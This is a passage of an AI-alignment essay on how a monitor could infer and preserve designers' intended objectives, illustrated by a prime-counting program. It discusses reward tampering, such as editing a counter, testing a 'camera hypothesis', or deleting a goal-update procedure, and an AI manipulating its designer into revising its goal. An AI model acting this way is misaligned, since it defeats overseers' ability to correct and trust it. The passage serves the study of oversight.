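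If the program has never tested a number above a million, its record fits "prime" and "no divisor in the table" equally well. The philosopher Saul Kripke posed the general form of this problem in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. She is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always meant "quus" by "plus", and so should have answered 5. Quus is a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

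Her past sums fit both functions. If she explains that she adds by counting out two heaps and then counting them together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Her disposition to answer 125 does not settle which answer is correct, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

Kripke also considered whether a machine could settle the matter, since a machine seems to embody exactly one function. He replied that real machines are finite and break down, and that whether an odd output counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to compute. A monitor is in the same position. It would find the table by reading the new code, and could prove that the rule first fails at 1,018,081, but this is a failure only if the designers meant "prime". If they had put the table in the first version themselves, the monitor would have to decide whether they had made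 a mistake or deliberately chosen a fast filter.

The philosopher David Lewis answered such puzzles by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones unless something rules this out. His view favours "prime" over a rule with 168 arbitrary numbers in it, and "plus" over "quus". But a monitor that prefers the simplest reading can choose the wrong one. "The number in the counter" is simpler than "the number of different primes found", and the two were equal until the fraud.

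### When 5 stops being prime

The program next extends its arithmetic to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Ordinary whole numbers are the ones where *b* is zero. In this larger system 5 has new factors:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

A Gaussian integer counts as prime if every way of writing it as a product of two factors uses 1, −1, i or −i as one of them. Those four numbers and zero don't count as prime. By this definition 3 is still prime, but 5 is not. An ordinary prime stays prime only if it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 13 of the 25 primes below 100 do.

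The program has not made an error here, because mathematicians really do use "prime" in this way. The instruction to find as many primes as possible now has several readings:

| Reading of "prime" | 3 | 5 | 2 + i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary primes only, as before | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaussian primes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary whole numbers that are still prime in the larger system | Yes | No | No |
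| "Only 1 and itself divide it", word for word | No | No | No |

The last reading rejects everything because i divides every Gaussian integer. For instance, 3 is i × (−3i).

We can't use the saved code to choose between these readings, since it does not accept 2 + i as an input. Past behaviour supports keeping 5 but covers no numbers like 2 + i. The designers would choose the first reading if they wanted primes for encryption, but might prefer the second if they were studying how numbers factorise. They may also have had no intention either way, because it never occurred to them that the program would change its number system.

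In the Gaussian integers, 5 factors into the primes 2 + i and 2 − i. Multiplying each of these by −1, i and −i gives three more primes, for a total of eight. A program that maximizes its score would favor counting all eight as different, because it would then earn eight points where 5 used to earn one.

### Ontological crises

The program now faces an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If its utility function refers to things in that model, and the agent replaces the model with a better one, the function may no longer be well defined. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model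 may not include atoms.

His remedy is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and use the old score. A new state may correspond to several old ones, so the translation, which he calls φ, gives probabilities:

U(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a second translation, from the old model back to the new one. If the agent translates a state in the new model into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. A computer search adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch.

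He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It scores 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It believes that the corridor has four squares, then discovers that there are five. The best of ten searches matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second (probability 0.503) and the old third (0.496). The agent therefore still scores 1 only at the right end, which de Blanc considers the intuitive result.

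But suppose the designers wanted the agent at the right end because they believed a charging socket stood there, three steps from the left wall. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left wall" were the same square, so both intentions gave the same utility function. In the new model, the right end is the fifth square, and the square three steps from the left wall is the fourth. The translation sends the agent to the fifth, away from the socket. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might stand one step short of the end. The socket appears in neither model, so the models can't be used to determine which square the designers intended.

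The translation cannot use such facts, because De Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled the states. Suppose the prime-number program's old model had two states, "prime found" (the counter rises) and "nothing found" (it does not). A better model splits "prime found" into "counter rises, real prime" and "counter rises, false prime". If the program observes only the counter, and both new states lead to the same future readings, a translation that maps both to the old "prime found" state can fit perfectly even though it gives a false prime the same score as a real one.

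A translation that preserves structure can mislead in the Gaussian case too. The norm of a Gaussian integer *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so translating each Gaussian integer into its norm preserves multiplication. This turns 2 + *i* into 5, which is prime. But it squares every ordinary whole number, turning 3 into 9 and 5 into 25, so no ordinary prime would earn a point again.

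De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. He presents it as a starting point for work on the problem, and he suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

### The message and what it refers to

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the utility function in terms of what the agent receives through its sensors, because new theories do not change those signals. For example, the agent could maximise a reward that its designers send. De Blanc rejects this option because any reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue further that an agent that learns its goal from a signal can never separate the signal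 from what the signal refers to.

Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. He grants the designers a magic box that always displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world really is. A camera films the box, and a computer passes the number to an AI as its reward. The AI has to learn which actions raise the reward, and two hypotheses fit all its experience:

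- **Box hypothesis:** the reward is the number on the box.
- **Camera hypothesis:** the reward is the number that reaches the computer.

The AI could test the hypotheses by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The computer then receives a 1, as the camera hypothesis predicts. Every such test must come out the same way, because the AI learns about its reward only from what reaches the computer. So even a perfect measure of the right thing fails to convey the goal. Tyler describes a similar failure, in which a superintelligence has to cool the planet and minimise the readings of its thermometers, and dips the thermometers in liquid nitrogen.

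Whether an agent would run such a test depends on how much it could gain. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, tampering would earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true, and the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of only 1%. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent loses at most 0.6 by spending a step on the test. With 10,000 steps left, the possible gain is 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 and the expected gain is 40, so the test is worth running. With only ten steps left, the expected gain is 0.04, and the agent does better to keep working.

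Cohen sets out the paper's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses against each other at little cost.
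5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The fifth and sixth support a much larger conclusion, that such an agent would seize control of its reward and that humanity would not survive. An agent that meets the first four already has a reason to test the hypotheses and then prefer the signal.

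Cohen names cases where the assumptions fail. A short-sighted agent may decide the test isn't worth running. An agent that has seen nothing but chess would probably believe that reward comes from winning at chess, because a theory that includes computers and memory cells is far more complicated. The prime-number program differs from the chess agent once it starts to improve itself. Although its world is arithmetic, it then needs a model of its own code and memory, which includes the counter.

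Critics dispute whether agents trained by reward would pursue reward. They point out that people do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Cohen answers that people also have inborn drives, so they are poor evidence about agents that learn only from reward. He adds that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another can do well only by working out where the score comes from. The video game argument is a good reason to expect a capable agent to consider where its reward comes from. It is weaker evidence that the agent would act on the camera hypothesis outside games, which Cohen infers without an experiment.

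By this argument, a monitor can't get its reference objective from a log of past rewards alone, because the log fits the intended objective, "find primes", and "receive points" equally well. If the monitor learned its own job from rewards for good reports, its own objective would be ambiguous in the same way.

In the interview, Cohen objects to telling the agent in words to find primes, saying there is no clear method for turning a sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Language models do now act on written instructions, but they act on whatever meaning of "prime" they learned in training, so the question of what fixes that meaning remains.

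### Pointing at a value

Abram Demski uses the phrase "stable pointers to value" for this problem in a series of posts listed in *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019). A pointer is anything that identifies the intended objective without spelling it out, such as a reward, a description or a reference to a person. It is stable if it keeps identifying the same thing while the agent learns and acts.

Suppose the reference objective is "whatever Ada counts as a prime", where Ada is the designer. This would settle the Gaussian case, because the monitor could ask her. But the program can influence Ada. If it persuaded her that every odd number is prime, its score would rise without it tampering with the code or the counter. Defining the objective as what Ada meant on the day she wrote the instruction prevents this, because the program can't change the past. But it also prevents Ada from updating the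 objective when she changes her mind, so the monitor would treat her switch to twin primes as a fault.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) addresses the first danger with a utility function that scores outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. An AI would then gain nothing by changing people's values to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard still wants the function to follow humanity's values as they develop, so somebody has to distinguish development from manipulation.

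*The Pointers Problem* describes a further difficulty. People want certain things to actually be true, such as their friends being happy, and not just to appear true. But they express these wishes using concepts in their own heads, and some of those concepts may not correspond to anything real. A person may sincerely want to please her ancestors' spirits, but an AI with an accurate model of the world may find nothing in it that corresponds to them. The post calls this the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values.

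Hibbard's answer to wireheading is to define utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of over its observations. In his simplest example, the world has three hidden switches. The agent normally observes two of them and scores a point whenever its output matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. With unaltered observations, it can work out the third switch 99% of the time. Overwriting them would leave it guessing and right only half the time, so it has no reason to deceive itself.

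The designers in this example can't name the third switch in advance, because the agent has not yet learned its model, so they describe it as the variable that the agent does not observe. Hibbard acknowledges that such a description may match nothing in the model, or several things. He expects designers to write descriptions flexible enough for real systems, but self-improvement makes this harder, because the model keeps changing. A designer might specify "the list where the program records its primes", and the program might later keep separate lists of promising candidates, numbers that passed a quick test and numbers it has proved prime.

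Because the learned model is approximate, a utility function defined over it is approximate too. Hibbard therefore builds regular updates into the agent's definition. These updates can conflict with the agent's current utility function. Suppose the prime-number program currently counts every number that passes the Fermat test with base 2, and its next update would restrict the count to real primes. Below a million, 78,498 primes and 245 composite numbers pass the test. Under the current function, skipping the update is worth 78,743 points and accepting it is worth 78,498, so the program has a reason to delete the update procedure.

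Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The designers' intention includes the procedure for improving the function, but the agent maximises only the current estimate. If a monitor saved that estimate as its reference objective, it would make the same mistake and block the corrections that the designers had planned. The monitor should preserve the update procedure as well. Hibbard proposes an agent that models its values and their updates together, which he thinks makes it less likely to remove the updates. He concedes that he has no proof that the designers' intention would survive, and he recommends estimating the probability of failure and reducing it.

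### How much agreement is enough?

A teacher can correct a child's arithmetic without solving Kripke's problem, and the child usually goes on in the expected way. Programmers likewise fix bugs without a theory of what makes them bugs. Kripke thought that talk of meaning depends on this kind of practice. A community says that someone means "plus" when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and corrects her when they do not. On this deflationary view, a monitor can do its job without knowing what ultimately fixes the meaning of "prime", as long as it agrees with the designers about the cases that arise and accepts correction about the rest.

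For many systems this is a good reply. If the designers need only primes below a million, the table of 168 primes and the exact test give the same results, and a monitor can check every number in the range. Use can also expose mistakes. If a composite number gets into an encryption key, the key will usually fail to decrypt messages correctly, and somebody will notice. The designers don't need to consider Gaussian integers if the program only handles ordinary integers.

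The reply works only if new cases arrive slowly enough for people to judge them, and self-improvement can produce them much faster. If a system makes 10,000 changes a day and one in 1,000 raises a new question about its objective, its designers face ten of these questions a day. Some will concern methods the designers do not understand. Anyone with a calculator can check that 1,018,081 is 1,009 squared and therefore not prime, but few people could judge whether a new branch of mathematics preserves what they meant by "prime".

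People also correct one another successfully because they are alike. A child who has learned to add small numbers naturally goes on to larger ones as the teacher does, so a few examples are enough. A program that has redesigned its own way of learning might generalize differently from the same examples. It might also have changed since its last correction, so past success in correcting it is weaker evidence of future success than it would be with a child.

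An agent that maximises a score has an incentive to choose whichever reading of its instructions scores highest. Most ordinary misunderstandings involve no such incentive. A student who misreads a definition, for example, usually gains nothing by it. The prime-number program can compare readings and choose the one that earns eight points for 5 instead of one. A small and harmless ambiguity in the instruction can then determine most of what the program does.

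In the Gaussian case, a cautious monitor could keep awarding points for ordinary primes, including 5, and award none for numbers like 2 + i until the designers decide. Their decision would become an authorised revision to the reference objective. This is practical if the designers can answer soon and the program loses little by waiting. If they can't, the monitor has to infer what they would have wanted from whatever evidence they left.

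## Can the monitor work out what the designers intended?

Designers leave several kinds of evidence about what they meant: the wording of the goal, how they came to write it, the situations they tested it in, and their own behaviour. Developers of language models also leave long prose documents. Each method below starts from one of these.

### A language without ambiguity

Designers could try to state the goal so exactly that nobody has to infer anything. Yampolskiy suggests writing goals in an artificial language that excludes ambiguity, with Loglan and Lojban, two languages based on formal logic, as starting points. The language would also have to describe states of the universe precisely, perhaps down to single particles.

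Yampolskiy worries that a machine could carry out orders to the letter with terrible results. In a joke he retells, a 60-year-old husband wishes for a wife 30 years younger than himself, and a fairy makes him 90. The Open-Source Wish Project tried to write wishes that nobody could misread. Its wish for immortality runs to more than 200 words and defines "year" by an international standard, yet readers still found many faults. The version Yampolskiy prints allows the wisher's body to return to an age "matching the number of years I started", apparently a slip for "stated".

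Exact wording helps against a wish-granter that is merely literal. A hostile one would search for the worst outcome the wording allows, and a benevolent one would hardly need the wish. In the Gaussian case, a formal definition of "prime" would have settled whether the prime-number program should count 5. But the program's original utility function was already exact. The mistake was that it referred only to the counter.

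Yampolskiy himself warns that the chance of a critical error grows exponentially as a wish becomes more formal. He gives no calculation, and no probability can grow exponentially for long, but the chance of avoiding every critical error does shrink exponentially with the number of clauses if each carries the same independent risk. If that risk is 2%, the chance that the whole text is free of critical errors is 82% with 10 clauses, 36% with 50 and 2% with 200. He concludes only that a formal language for wishes may be a step in the right direction. A monitor could use it for things the designers understand thoroughly, such as what a prime number is, but would need other evidence to find their mistakes.

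### The history of a goal

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted an AI that would act well even if all its programmers had defined the right action wrongly, instead of "blindly following a definition that has outlived the intent of the programmers". Under his proposal, causal validity semantics, the AI treats its goal as the result of a chain of causes that runs from what the programmers wanted, through the design in their heads, to the code they wrote. If the chain includes a cause that the programmers would not accept as a reason, such as a typing error or a misunderstanding, the AI treats the result as a mistake.

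Take the early version of the prime-number program that skipped even numbers and so never counted 2. The code alone does not show whether the designers wanted this, but its history might:

| What the records contain | What caused the line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A comment that skipping even numbers halves the work | A wish for speed | Error, because nobody decided to exclude 2 |
| Notes that the encryption method needs odd primes | A decision about the goal | Intended |
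| An earlier draft that started the search at 2, and no reason for the change | Probably a slip | Ask the designers |

*Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki summary on the Alignment Forum, compares causal validity semantics with a simpler scheme in the same book. The simpler scheme lets an AI recover from errors in the content of its highest goals, while causal validity semantics is also supposed to cover errors in the basic design of the goal system. For example, designers might build a program that can represent the counter's value but not the possibility that the counter is wrong. Correcting the content would not help such a program, because it has no place to store the correction.

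In *Re: QUES: CFAI +* (2002), a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky illustrates the method with an imagined conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. The programmer tells her that if her actions horrify the people who built her, she should suspect a fault in her design, even if her own reasoning finds none. This rule of thumb has exceptions. For example, selfish programmers might be horrified to find that their AI had become altruistic and would not make them kings of the world. The test is whether the programmers would still object if they were more intelligent.

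The method depends on accurate and fairly complete records, which a self-improving AI might be able to edit. The monitor also needs to know which causes the designers would accept, which is itself a question about their intentions. The message works through a conversation but contains no procedure that a programmer could run. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who actually had such a conversation would be in serious trouble, because an AI that clever should have learned these things much earlier.

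### The stated reward as evidence

A goal's history includes the situations in which the designers tried it out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses those situations to estimate mathematically what the designers intended. It treats the reward function they wrote as evidence of what they want, not as the definition of it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot called Rob to fetch a pot of gold. She expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching the gold and for preferring dirt. Rob then meets lava, which Alice never thought of and gave no penalty, so a robot that took her reward literally would drive into it.

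The calculation rests on one assumption, that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(stated | true) ∝ exp(β × average true reward in training)

The left side is the probability that Alice writes a particular reward, given what she truly wants. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To find the average on the right, imagine that Rob follows the stated reward in the training environment, and score the result by the true reward. The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

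P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true)

P(true) is how likely each true reward seemed before anyone saw what Alice wrote.

Suppose Rob can reach the gold in training by crossing six cells of dirt or four of grass. Rob loses 1 point for each dirt cell. Alice writes a reward that deducts 3 points for each grass cell, so Rob crosses the dirt. For simplicity, suppose the only other reward she could have written would have sent Rob over the grass, and set β to 1.

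- If she truly thinks grass costs 3, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −12. The formula gives a 99.8% chance that she would write the reward she did.
- If she truly thinks grass costs only 1, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the chance is 12%.

If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, Rob can now be 89% sure that Alice really minds grass. But it has learned nothing about lava. The training map contained none, so the two numbers are the same however much Alice minds lava, and her silence about it is not evidence that she doesn't care.

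Now suppose that the gold is worth 20 points, and Rob can cross two cells of dirt and two of lava or go round over eight cells of dirt. It considers three values for a cell of lava equally likely:

| True value of a lava cell | Through the lava | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | 12 |
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| +10 | 38 | 12 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |
| Worst case | −2 | 12 |

Knowing that it is uncertain does not save Rob if it maximises the average, since the average still favours the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which goes round. (A worst case also needs a fixed point of comparison, because adding a constant to some of the rewards could otherwise change the choice. In their tests, comparing with typical behaviour in training worked best.)

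They tested the method on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When Rob had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, the method reliably avoided the lava. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one giving the same reading as for the target. In a harder version, Rob received 50 numbers for each cell and no indicator for lava. The method still worked well if Alice's reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did much worse if the reward used a program that classified every cell as dirt, grass or target, partly because the program sometimes classified lava as the target.

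The prime-number program's stated reward is its counter. Its designers assumed the program could raise the counter only by finding a prime. In that setting, "raise the counter" and "find primes" lead to the same behaviour, so the stated reward is equally good evidence for either goal. Once the program can edit its own code, the two goals can lead to different behaviour. Setting the counter to a million scores 1,000,000 if the goal is to raise the counter and 0 if it is to find primes, while an hour of searching for primes scores 100 under either goal. Searching therefore has the better worst case. A monitor could reason this way only if the designers had saved a description of the setting along with the reward function.

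But a cautious program can miss some of what the designers wanted. In the Gaussian case, the program cannot determine whether the designers meant ordinary primes or Gaussian ones. The number 5 counts only on the first reading and 2 + i only on the second, so both score zero in the worst case. The program would look only for numbers that count on both readings, such as 3, 7 and 11, and ignore 12 of the 25 ordinary primes below 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would likewise avoid an unfamiliar terrain that turned out to be a giant pot of gold.

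The method also needs a list of possible true rewards that includes the right one or something close to it. A monitor whose list contained only "raise the counter" and "find numbers that pass the Fermat test" would never infer that the designers wanted primes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, requires little else of the list except that Bayesian inference over it is feasible. The original method also models the designers' errors as independent, although people often repeat the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking designers follow-up questions will be the key to correcting misspecified goals.

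### What behaviour leaves open

Perhaps the monitor could learn from what the designers do instead of what they write. Suppose it watches Ada, who designed the program, delete the composite numbers from the list of primes. She also deletes one prime, 1,009. The monitor then has to work out whether she made a mistake or wanted that number removed.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that her behaviour cannot answer this by itself. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which is the way she turns wants into actions. Together the two produce her behaviour, π:

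*p*(R) = π

The monitor sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, so every reward function remains possible. Here are four explanations of Ada's deletions:

| What Ada wants | How she acts on it | Why she deleted 1,009 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes on the list, composites off it | Sensibly, with occasional slips | By mistake |
| Composites on the list, primes off it | In exactly the opposite way to the sensible planner | The one time she got what she wanted |
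| Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted | No reason |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | She wanted to |

All four predict every deletion she would make, including those in situations the monitor hasn't seen yet, so more observation does not help. Acting cautiously does not protect an AI that has no other information about the reward either. Whatever it does, its loss under one of the possible reward functions is at least half the worst possible loss.

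Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. By this measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols. The last two are simpler still, because they need almost nothing beyond a description of the behaviour, whereas the first needs a detailed account of when and how Ada makes mistakes.

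The result about reversal has been proved for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the last two is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that people's biases vary in ways that are hard to describe, cultures disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. The proven result is enough to cause trouble for a monitor, because confusing a goal with its opposite is the worst mistake it could make.

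Looking inside an agent's mind can help show what it wants. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the winner the money. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he has the tens. These opposite wants lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when her chances were high or low. Even this works only if a variable named "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning. A monitor can read a program's code in this way, but it can't read the designer's brain.

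People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If the designers tell the monitor that Ada knows her small primes and does not work against her own aims, it can reject the other three explanations and classify the deletion of 1,009 as a slip. With enough data, it can then learn the rest. Inverse reward design relies on a similar assumption, that designers are fairly good at writing rewards for familiar situations. The monitor can't confirm such assumptions from behaviour alone, so somebody has to supply them, and a false assumption can lead the monitor to a wrong conclusion with high confidence.

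An AI that serves inferred preferences may also gain by making Ada easier to satisfy, which is the danger Hibbard wanted to rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann propose detecting this by measuring how badly her new behaviour scores on her original reward. But their measure has no natural zero, because Ada was never fully rational and so even leaving her alone counts as a loss. An AI that minimised this loss might take control away from her for her own good.

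### Specifications in prose

Developers of language models now write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how they want their models to behave. These documents contain both broad principles and rules for particular cases, and developers use them in training. A monitor could adopt one as its reference objective, but it would then have to decide whether a given answer complies with it.

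Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how far such documents settle hard cases. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set two of the values against each other. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs. They selected over 300,000 of these requests, put them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

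Models from different companies may diverge because their makers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, which OpenAI trains to follow a single published specification. They gave the specification to three AI judges and asked whether each model's answers complied. By the judges' majority vote, all five models broke the specification in 0.7% of the scenarios where they agreed most and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When very different answers all fail, the rules may conflict. For example, under one principle, models should assume that a user has good intentions, while other principles restrict information that could cause harm. If a researcher asks for risky information, both answering and refusing can be violations.

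The judges often disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found 48.1% problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two of them agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time, which sounds better than it is. The average agreement was about 72%, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would already agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

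κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A value of 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the text, not to oversights. In one scenario, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied it. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude judged it inaccurate to leave out two well-established theories. No judge was consistently the strictest, so the monitor could not simply correct for one judge's strictness.

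These scenarios were written to be difficult, and agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher. The judges were all AI models from 2025, and newer ones might agree more. But the failure rate depends heavily on the rule for combining verdicts. In the most contested scenarios, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if an objection from any one judge was enough. A monitor that raised an alarm at every objection would therefore raise far more alarms than one that followed the majority, even if the models behaved the same way.

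The document may leave out some of what the designers intended. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the people and programs that rank a model's answers in training must use their own discretion. The trained model then reflects their choices as well as the text. A monitor that had only the text could mistake one of those choices for drift. A monitor would do better to keep the examples and rulings too, and to report disagreement among its judges as a possible fault in the specification. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such disagreements to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples.

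### Whose intention counts, and when?

Once Ada had switched from wanting all primes to wanting twin primes, even a monitor that could read her intentions perfectly would need to know which ones to enforce. It could hold the program to what she meant at the start or to what she wants now. It could also let the program's own goal develop, but not too quickly.

| Standard | Ada switches to twin primes | The program talks Ada into counting odd numbers | Ada can no longer be reached |
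|---|---|---|---|
| Her original intention | Blocks the switch | Blocks it | Still gives an answer |
| Her present wishes | Allows it | Allows it | Gives no new answers |
| Gradual development | Allows it if it is slow enough | Allows it if it is slow enough | Lets the program go on changing |

The original intention is hardest to manipulate, but keeping it also keeps the designers' early mistakes. Yudkowsky's later essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists ways to cause a catastrophe. One is to build an AI that perfectly preserves some feature of itself through every improvement, when its programmers have misunderstood what that feature does.

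The third standard comes from Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. A metagoal is a goal about how a system manages its other goals. Goertzel describes one family of metagoals that aims at goal stability, in which the main goals settle and then hardly change, and another that aims at moderated goal evolution, in which they may keep changing but only at a measured pace. He doubts that human goals copied into a machine would stay coherent, since they are ambiguous and still evolving. He also rejects having one AI guard another's goals once the AIs reach human level, because the guard helps only if its own motives are right, and the guarded system could bribe or negotiate with others to get around its limits.

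His mathematics for stability starts from the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be one round of self-revision and *d* the distance between two possible states of the system, including its goals. F is a contraction if, for some number *c* below 1,

*d*(F(*x*), F(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every pair of states *x* and *y*. Each revision is then smaller than the last. If the first moves the system by 1 unit and *c* is 0.9, the second moves it by at most 0.9 and the third by at most 0.81. However many revisions follow, they can't move it more than 10 units in total.

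Under the theorem, repeated revision also leads to the same end point from any starting point. This is a problem for a monitor because two programs that began with different goals but revised themselves by the same F would end up with the same goal. The end point depends on the revision process and not on what the designers first wrote, so a stable goal may still be the wrong one. Moderated evolution gives even less protection, because a limit of 1% per version would have allowed all the drift in the earlier example, where agreement with the original fell to 37%.

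Goertzel presents his proofs as sketches and does not promise absolute guarantees. He also suggests a hybrid system that lets its goals evolve when that seems manageable and goes back to keeping them stable when things are too uncertain. A monitor could adopt only the second part, freezing the reference objective whenever there is doubt and leaving its development entirely to the designers.

The best standard for a monitor is probably the original intention plus every revision the designers have since approved, unless the monitored AI manipulated them into approving it. If Ada chose twin primes after reading a new proof, her decision counts, but if she decided that odd numbers were prime after a month of messages from the program, the monitor should show the messages to her colleagues before it changes anything. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Aileen similarly concludes that her programmers are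 more likely to be wrong if, to get her to agree with them, they start to contradict what they once taught her about recognising mistakes.

### When to ask and when to act first

The monitor can often ask Ada. Her answer settles the matter if she is entitled to decide, understands the question, has not been manipulated, and can reply before anything irreversible happens. This holds even if she never had an intention about the case, as with the Gaussian integers, because she can decide now. An input such as Holtman's terminal could then deliver her authorised revision to the program.

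If two designers with equal authority give different answers, asking them shows only that they have no shared intention. They then need a decision rule, such as a vote, and the monitor can't derive one from evidence about what each of them wants. Asking also helps little if Ada can't understand the question. The monitor may have to turn a question about an unfamiliar branch of mathematics into one about results, such as whether she would accept a list that left out 5.

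Yudkowsky's dialogue offers a rule for choosing which error to risk when an answer would come too late. Aileen should normally go along with her programmers, because she can probably fix things later if they are wrong, whereas wrongly defying them may do permanent damage. A monitor can apply the same reasoning to the AI it watches. Suppose that at three in the morning the program starts to delete the only copy of its list of primes, which took a year to compile at 100 primes an hour. The monitor can block the deletion until Ada wakes at eight, since the program can still delete the list then if that is what she intended.

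- Pausing the program until then costs at most 500 primes.
- Letting it continue could cost all 876,000.

Pausing is better if the chance that the deletion is a fault exceeds 500/876,000, or about 0.06%. So even a monitor whose alarms are false nine times out of ten should pause the program and wait for Ada. The same calculation would not justify rewriting the program's objective at three in the morning, because the monitor might misread the intention and Ada would lose nothing more by deciding herself at eight.

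Pausing the program can itself do harm. If the program managed the capacity of an online service, five hours without it could do more damage than the suspected fault. The designers have to decide in advance which state is safe enough to hold until someone answers.

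## How would the monitor restore the objective, and would the repair last?

Pausing the AI stops a fault from doing more damage but does not repair it. A monitor can intervene before the AI installs a change, at fixed times, while the AI works, or after finding a fault. A monitor that acts later has more to undo.

### Before the AI installs a change

*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) proposes a Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, which checks every new version of an AI against a fixed goal before the AI may run it. Goertzel first sketched the design in a 2010 blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem*, named after a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals.

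The design has seven parts, and the AI can replace only three of them:

| Part | What it does | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores any possible future, including the state of the AI's own code, by how well it fulfils the goal | No |
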